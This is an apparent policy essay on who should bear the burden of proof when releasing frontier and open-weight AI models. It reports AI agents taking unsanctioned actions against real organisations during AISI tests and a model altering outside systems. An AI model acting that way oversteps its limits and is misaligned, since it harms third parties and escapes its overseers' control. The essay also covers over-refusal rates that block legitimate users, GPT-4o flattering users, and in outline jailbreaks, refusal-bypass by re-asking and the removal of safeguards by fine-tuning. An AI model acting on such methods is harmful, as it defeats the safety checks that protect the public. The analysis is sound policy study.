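Operating Astra safely is more demanding. OpenAI says that monitoring Astra whenever customers use it with tools takes significant computing power. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If a safeguard wrongly stops only 1 task in 1,000, it will interrupt 100,000 tasks out of every 100 million.

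SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, measured the same trade-off. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent. A developer could make almost any model safe by having it refuse nearly everything, so a safety case should also report how much useful work the safeguards prevent.

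Costs may also change after release. A company that can afford to monitor a few hundred testers closely may find it too expensive to do the same for millions of customers, particularly if a competitor doesn't. Anyone judging whether safe operation is feasible therefore has to consider how many people will use the model and which safeguards the developer will keep paying for.

OpenAI can limit Astra's cyber functions because customers use the model through OpenAI's own computers, which lets the company check identities, watch how people use the model and withdraw access. Criminals may still steal a vetted user's account, so OpenAI requires extra account security from individual members of Daybreak Blue. A developer loses most of these controls once a model's weights are public.

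The presumption of access depends on whether the developer can operate the model safely. Once that has been shown, anyone who wants a further restriction should have to show that it can be enforced, because a rule that criminals evade burdens honest users without giving much protection. Until a model has been shown to be safe, the difficulty of enforcing limits is a reason against releasing it, since the developer may be unable to correct a mistake.

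### Who should judge

OpenAI had most of the evidence about Astra, including the model's weights, its unedited reasoning, versions trained not to refuse, and records of earlier models in use. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. They relied on a report that OpenAI has not published in full because some details could help attackers.

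The same leaders also had commercial reasons to release the model, though this does not mean that they judged badly. They delayed Astra, shelved its successor and published several results unfavourable to the company. But they chose what to disclose. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability. Outsiders can assess such a statement only if they know what the company tested and what it left out.

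Outside testers had less at stake in the release but also less access. Apollo could see Astra's reasoning on only two of its three days of testing and could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's at all, so it had to use an older model for comparison. An outside body with so little time can find some faults but cannot confirm a whole safety case.

More access would also bring risks. In one of its cybersecurity tests, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations, spread across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers switched off, took the other two. AISI said it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. On 1 October it described security changes to its testing, and on 23 October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved this way.

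It makes sense for the developer to produce the evidence and an independent body to judge it. The independent body can choose some of the tests, examine the raw results and ask for versions of the model without safeguards. It would need secure computers, skilled staff and enough time to do this properly. It would also need to see failed and abandoned tests, because a developer that runs twenty tests and reports only the best five can make almost any model look safe.

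If the evidence on safety is evenly balanced and a failure could be severe and hard to reverse, the decision should go against the developer. The independent body should still say in advance what evidence would be enough. Otherwise developers could face the kind of impossible demand for data that Teva faced with Plan B. No one can run 300 million realistic trials before every release, so a workable standard might combine fewer trials with tested safeguards, gradual access and a duty to report failures.

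Gradual access works best for AI models that run on the developer's computers, where a small group of users can reveal failures before anyone else gets access. OpenAI follows this pattern by using selected testers for advanced cybersecurity work. The evidence from early users is useful only if someone examines it before access expands, and OpenAI currently decides both when to expand access to Astra and whether the evidence supports doing so.

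## Releasing AI models that anyone can download

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied its files, whereas OpenAI can withdraw GPT-6 Astra and a government can order a drug or a solvent off the market. This makes the presumption of access harder to defend for open-weight models.

### Mistakes that last and mistakes that don't

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had turned out to have a dangerous fault, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it, but existing copies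 would have kept working.

Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Anyone who runs the model can leave its classifiers switched off. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of its weights, but users can remove it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already done this to thousands of text models. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken the safeguards by accident.

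Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its configuration, so its developer has to rely mainly on showing that the model lacks dangerous abilities, even after someone has tried to add them.

A mistaken restriction is easier to correct than a mistaken release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision. Waiting has drawbacks, though. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights. A hospital may need a model that runs on its own computers so that patients' records never leave the building. Without open models, businesses would also depend on a few suppliers that can raise prices or retire a product.

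Some of those losses are permanent too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American closed models, but they refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. If such models had been banned, lifting the ban a year later would not have helped with that attack.

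### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

In February 2019, OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August while it and outside researchers looked for misuse. In November, having found no strong evidence of misuse, it released the full model. OpenAI had put the burden of proof on itself for nine months, then accepted the lack of such evidence as sufficient reason for release.

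In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the U.S. Department of Commerce, considered whether the government should restrict, monitor or promote open weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and advised monitoring. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the drawbacks of restriction, including slower safety research and the chance that developers would move abroad. It also notes that the risks would remain if other countries did not impose similar limits.

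Monitoring has a weakness when nobody can reverse a release. If officials discover that a released model helps people make weapons, they can use that knowledge only to prepare defences and decide about the next model. Monitoring works best if dangerous abilities appear gradually or first in closed models.

NTIA based its conclusion on the models of 2024. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. On specific hacking tasks set by AISI, it did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex, a closed model whose cybersecurity abilities OpenAI had treated as High since February. OpenAI did so as a precaution, so the result does not prove that GLM-5.2 can cause severe harm. But OpenAI's rules require sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and users of GLM-5.2 can remove any safeguards it has.

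The following month another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published the weights of Kimi K3. ComplexDiscovery reported that K3 scored about three points below the strongest closed model on a widely used index of general ability.

According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. NTIA noted that these generators are much smaller than the models at the centre of its review. A rule for frontier models would therefore miss the best-documented harm from open weights and cover dangers that are still mostly predictions.

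### The marginal-risk test

Many defenders of open weights say that governments should consider only marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing tools already make possible. A 2024 paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this into a test with six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. Suppose officials worry that a new model will help criminals write fraudulent emails:

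1. They specify the threat. Criminals will use the model to imitate banks and steal passwords.
2. They assess the risk without open models. Criminals already write such emails themselves.
3. They assess existing defences, such as spam filters and banks' checks on unusual payments.
4. They present evidence of how much risk the open weights would add.
5. They consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
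6. They state their assumptions and what they remain unsure about.

"Marginal" here means compared with closed models and other technology such as the internet, not small, according to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by two of the test's developers. They also want people to assess the risk in advance.

If a government must complete these steps before it can restrict a model, it carries the burden of proof. When officials have no evidence for step 4, they have not shown any added risk, and the release goes ahead. This would happen often, since most research did not measure the marginal risk of open models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

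Officials may also be unable to get the evidence. Before a release, only the developer has the weights, so only the developer can find out what the model does after fine-tuning. The Environmental Protection Agency faced the same circular problem with untested chemicals. A government could avoid this by requiring developers to complete the test's six steps themselves, which would put the burden of proof on them.

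*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the size of the added risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks.

### A baseline that moves

Critics of the marginal-risk test object that each release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, and each release raises the risk of a serious attack by 5 per cent over the level after the previous one. The total risk is then 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times the original.

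| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the original level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |

Every developer can truthfully say that its own model added only 5 per cent to the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to the frog that fails to notice the water getting hotter. Risk can also rise suddenly. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that if one company weakens its protections, that could lead many others to do the same at once.

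A fixed baseline would avoid the problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline that includes the riskiest models already available with one that includes only older technology, such as what existed in 2023. It finds that developers do not consistently say which they use. If a regulator capped the total increase over a fixed baseline at 15 per cent, the third release in the example would exceed the cap, bringing the total to nearly 16 per cent.

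Defenders of the moving baseline reply that refusing one release achieves little if equivalent models exist. In the example, stopping only the tenth model would leave risk 55 per cent above the original level instead of 63 per cent. If the tenth model were no more useful to attackers than the ninth, stopping it might not reduce risk at all, and honest users would still lose its benefits.

This is a good reply to someone who wants one company to hold back alone. It is weaker against a rule that covers all ten companies, because such a rule could prevent the whole increase. GovAI adds that an equivalent model can still do harm, because accidents such as bad medical advice probably increase with the number of users. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that counting models that competitors are expected to release might lead each company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects the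 others to.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes in August 2025. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but this is little evidence of what an attacker could do after altering it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore altered the larger gpt-oss model to see how dangerous they could make it.

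They imagined an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. First they rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero without harming its general ability. They then trained it further in biology, using expert material and a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using hacking exercises.

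They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below its High threshold in both fields. In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse on OpenAI's other tests. It remained well below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model, with web access. In cybersecurity it did worse than o3.

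Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase biological risk but would not significantly advance what the best models could do. Their comparison with other open-weight models may have overstated the added risk, because they fine-tuned only gpt-oss, and an attacker could presumably have made the other models more dangerous too. But the release is permanent, and attackers may later find better ways of altering the model than OpenAI knew in 2025.

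OpenAI used a fixed limit, its High threshold, and a moving one, a comparison with other open-weight models. The threshold stays the same when a competitor releases a stronger model, unless OpenAI rewrites its rules, but the comparison changes with every open-weight release. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) criticises the decision for relying on a "moving target" and for lacking external oversight. OpenAI did consult outsiders. METR (2025) reviewed the test method but did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

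Özcan and colleagues add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI had delayed gpt-oss to do more testing, but no rule required its competitors to do the same.

### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 made this a political dispute. American officials accused Moonshot of building it by distillation, or training it on the outputs of another model. Moonshot denied this. Some officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

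On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an industry letter against such restrictions. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which carries the full text. The signatories include Google and OpenAI, whose main products are closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier AI company that declined to sign.

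The letter says that open weights let small businesses and universities build on advanced AI, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It acknowledges that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace. But it argues that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. It calls for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", which would put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a model. Taken literally, this standard would allow restrictions against an irreversible harm only after the harm had happened.

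Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A ban on their use by American businesses would do nothing about misuse, he argued, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed three other measures:

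- keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China;
- act against distillation on an industrial scale;
- require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

Amodei rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He thinks people should test whether open models pose a greater risk instead of deciding in advance.

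His proposal would make developers produce evidence, but he did not say who should prevail if the tests were inconclusive.

Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models, and Anthropic competes with those models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that a large company can absorb the cost of mandatory tests more easily than a small team. The firm approves of exempting less capable models, as Amodei suggests, but does not think AI companies alone should decide where the exemption ends.

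#### How much evidence a restriction needs

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) made a more explicit case for putting the burden of proof on governments a year earlier. It argued that the law should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. It would also require the evidence for a restriction to reach a minimum level of confidence. It argued that nobody would accept limits on electricity or the web without specific and compelling evidence of harm.

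This is close to the original Toxic Substances Control Act. Most of the American asbestos ban failed because officials did not meet that law's requirements. Such requirements could be even harder to meet for a model that nobody has used yet.

The article also relied on its judgment that the best models in 2025 gave attackers only negligible advantages. OpenAI's decision a year later to class Astra as Critical makes that judgment difficult to maintain for cybersecurity. However, the article accepted requirements for independent tests before release and a documented decision, "if necessary". These would put a burden of production on developers, much as Amodei's proposal would, and leave the burden of persuasion with the government.

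#### Whether federal review should cover open models

The American government had meanwhile set up a voluntary safety review for advanced AI models that apparently left out open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea but sees no reason for the exemption. He cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached an outside company's systems during a security test and altered them. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy argues that this was no reason to test it less.

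Some people object that testing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can sometimes remove safeguards from closed models too. The gpt-oss tests suggest a better answer, which is to remove the safeguards before testing, because an open-weight model that is safe only with them in place has not been shown to be safe for release.

### Whether a restriction would work

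A restriction on open weights might have little effect if other developers soon publish equally capable models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Epoch AI's 2024 estimate was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 tasks that test particular skills. The seven-month figure comes mainly from a simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that simulation, the open-weight model GLM-5.2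 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

Open-weight models may also be cheaper for attackers. AISI estimated that a long attempt on the network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but asking again a few times usually worked.

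If the lag stayed the same, open-weight models would match Astra's cyber abilities between January and April 2027. But AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent advances. AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), jointly assessed Kimi K3 and found it significantly below the newest frontier models in cybersecurity. The Decoder reported that K3 was still better than GLM-5.2 and that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

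AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Withholding a model for six months could be worthwhile if software companies use the time to find and fix the flaws it could exploit. Six months would achieve much less against a biological weapon if, as Amodei fears, defences take years to build. A temporary restriction is therefore easier to justify for cyber capabilities, while a serious biological danger would be a reason to keep the weights closed much longer.

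Enforcement is another difficulty. When the American government issued its export order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic still controlled access to the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the government has to pursue everyone who holds a copy. MacCarthy thinks a ban could still do a great deal, because most people download weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the ban could reach those companies. He compares such a ban to gun control, which can improve public safety even if some criminals still get guns.

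The size of frontier models partly supports him. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tse and colleagues note that running and altering the largest models requires substantial computing power and expertise. A ban could stop many amateurs, but it would do little to stop a foreign government, which could use its own computers. Mishcon de Reya argues that chips are easier to control than weights because they are scarce and physically traceable.

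A government can enforce its decision most easily before release, when it deals with only one developer. Even then, it cannot control developers in other countries without international agreement. MacCarthy suggests that the United States could encourage cooperation by closing the American market to models that don't comply with its safety rules.

### Safeguards that survive tampering

Researchers are trying to build protections that users cannot easily remove. Casper and colleagues doubt that any will be permanent, because someone with enough data and computing power can undo the safeguards of any model. A practical aim is to make removing them so slow and expensive that few attackers will manage it.

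One of the more promising methods is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology. One filtering system needed less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

Filtering did not work for gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biology and cut several other biology datasets by about half, but the model did as well on biology tests as its general ability would suggest. Filtering seems to work best when developers can remove a whole field of knowledge. It may be much less useful in cybersecurity, where repairing a flaw takes many of the same skills as exploiting it.

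Because no safeguard is reliable, it matters a great deal what a model can do without safeguards, but few developers have published adequate tests of this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the study's criteria for evaluation, and most met none. If developers had carried the burden of proof by these criteria, nearly all of them would have failed to meet it, though this does not show that their models are dangerous.

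Applying that burden to every open-weight model would keep many harmless ones from the public. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for GLM-5.2's developer, Z.AI, limit their proposed framework to models near the frontier in dangerous fields. They want developers to act at lower levels of measured ability for these models than for closed ones, because corrections are mostly impossible after release.

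Developers could also offer such a model through their own servers first, as Casper and colleagues suggest, and publish the weights only after watching how people use it. This would leave time to correct mistakes, though developers would still need to test altered versions, because early use would not reveal everything an attacker could do by altering the weights. A delay with a fixed end date and stated conditions for release would burden researchers and businesses less than an indefinite ban.

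## The American order against Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model, the U.S. Commerce Department forbade the company to let foreign nationals use it without a licence. Anthropic had judged the model safe enough to release, and the government's testing scheme for new models was voluntary. Officials acted on unpublished evidence, which raises the question of how much proof a government should need in an emergency.

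Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump issues an executive order on voluntary testing of frontier models |
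| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warns officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them down for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

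The order barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company withdrew the model from its American customers too because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality. Even if Anthropic had applied the order only to foreigners, it would have been easy to evade. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that users can easily disguise their location, and that nothing in the order stopped an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner.

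### What Amazon found, according to Anthropic

Before the release, Anthropic, the American government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that none found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If that is true, officials reversed their judgment within days, but the claim comes from one unnamed source.

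Anthropic had not claimed that the safeguards were perfect. It expected people to find narrow jailbreaks and, eventually, universal ones. It relied on several layers of protection and kept customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse.

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. It says that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reproduced the exploit demonstration. If so, Amazon's examples show almost no marginal risk from Fable 5.

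This is one party's account of its own product, and it became less favourable over time. The 12 June statement described a technique for finding known, minor flaws. Anthropic first mentioned the exploit code on 30 June.

The comparison also covers only what Fable 5 did in Amazon's examples, and the same technique might make it do more. If the technique could also have led Fable 5 to a flaw in a bank's software that no weaker model could find, the weaker models' success on Amazon's examples would not have revealed it. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which its safeguards blocked as an extra precaution. An independent tester could check this by trying the technique on much harder targets.

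The nearest thing to an outside assessment came from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity. She read the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid. In an *Atlantic* article that Willison (2026) quotes, she explained that Fable 5 had refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but had agreed to fix it. The researchers then did some further steps by hand. She called this "the model working as intended" for defence. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

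### The government's reasons

News reports describe the Commerce letter differently. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Both reports can be right if Lutnick named a danger but gave no facts to support it.

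One White House official said they had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group of having already used the jailbreak. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had for this suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

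The two sides also disagree about the hours before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Other officials said Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". A refusal to cooperate might explain why officials resorted to an order, but it is not evidence that the model was dangerous.

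In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

CAISI's view is unclear. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period. Anthropic is the only source for the claim that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, but if CAISI did reach that conclusion, the government's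 case would be harder to understand.

On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked for the evidence behind the order. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidentiary threshold Commerce had applied, what tests it had relied on, whether other models could do the same things, and what would persuade it to lift the order. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary.

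Officials had a good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, since attackers could have used it. That reason doesn't apply to Anthropic, which already had the model and needed the details to repair it. Nor does it apply to a judge or a congressional committee that can hear secret evidence. In *Tummino*, the court could compare the health secretary's reason with years of records on Plan B, but nobody outside the government could make a similar comparison here.

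### The legal basis

Early reports disagreed about the law behind the order because the letter was secret. Just Security noted that Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and it cited other powers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) both identify these two:

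- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Lawfare, such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. Lawfare described the government's legal framework as at least "facially plausible".

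The order was broader than the rule on military intelligence, which applies to particular countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. It required a licence for foreigners of every nationality, even a nurse in Canada. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about foreign intelligence services some factual basis.

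It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The regulations treat the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But a user of Fable 5 receives only answers and never sees the weights or the code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

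Commerce could reply that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because foreign companies can use its answers to train their own. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country expressly excludes finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from them.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

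### The case for acting first

The best defence of the order is that officials did not have time to find out who was right. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes this as stopping the export first and judging the technical merits later. If foreign spies had used Fable 5 to break into a power company, no later decision could have undone the break-in. Commerce could lift a mistaken suspension, however, and it lifted this one after 18 days.

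Suppose that a two-week suspension does the public 1 unit of harm, and that leaving a dangerous model available for those two weeks would do 100 units. If the suspension would prevent all 100 units, it is worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 per cent. Officials can reasonably act on such a small chance before they finish their tests. But if attackers can get most of the same help from other models, the suspension might prevent only a tenth of the harm, which would raise the threshold to 10 per cent. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models therefore matters even in an emergency.

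The suspension also did harm. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Security teams lost a tool that helped them find flaws before attackers could. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models.

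These costs grow every week, while lack of time to investigate becomes a weaker excuse. The letter applied "until further notice" and set no date by which Commerce had to justify it. An order that expired after two weeks unless Commerce persuaded an independent body to extend it would have let officials act just as quickly. It would also have put the burden of proof on them once they had had time to gather evidence.

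### How the dispute ended

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for Mythos 5. He allowed a list of organisations to use it again, and said he could change the list at any time. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on it, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

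Fable 5 returned after Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that the answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a new one.

The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often, including ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the user gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Moussouris objected that oversensitive safeguards stop defenders while their adversaries keep working. The fix therefore made the service worse for honest users, even though Anthropic still considered the jailbreak minor.

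Anthropic made several promises about future models:

- It will give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share its repairs for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic also agreed to report malicious activity. Lutnick said the decision to lift the controls followed an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, but he did not say how large those risks had been on 12 June. FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that it was unclear which changes had persuaded the government. The settlement restored access but did not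 establish whether the original order was justified.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic objected to the standard of proof, arguing that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all frontier model releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone. As an alternative, it has drafted what it describes as an early version of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

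| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The jailbreak produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The user needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
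| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public or very easy to find |

Assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result if they think the formula understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. But if a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0.

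Amazon's technique was easy to use and soon became public, so it might score highly on the last two criteria. But Anthropic said it added nothing to what weaker models could do, which would still make it CJS-0. Officials who believed it could unlock more of the model's hacking ability would give it a higher level. The scale could not have settled that disagreement without new tests, but it does show that both sides needed to establish whether the technique gave users abilities that weaker models did not.

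Capability gain depends on which tools exist at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same result today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A zero is sensible for a flaw that defenders know about. But once several models can carry out advanced attacks, a jailbreak of another model may appear to add nothing. The marginal-risk test for open-weight models has the same problem.

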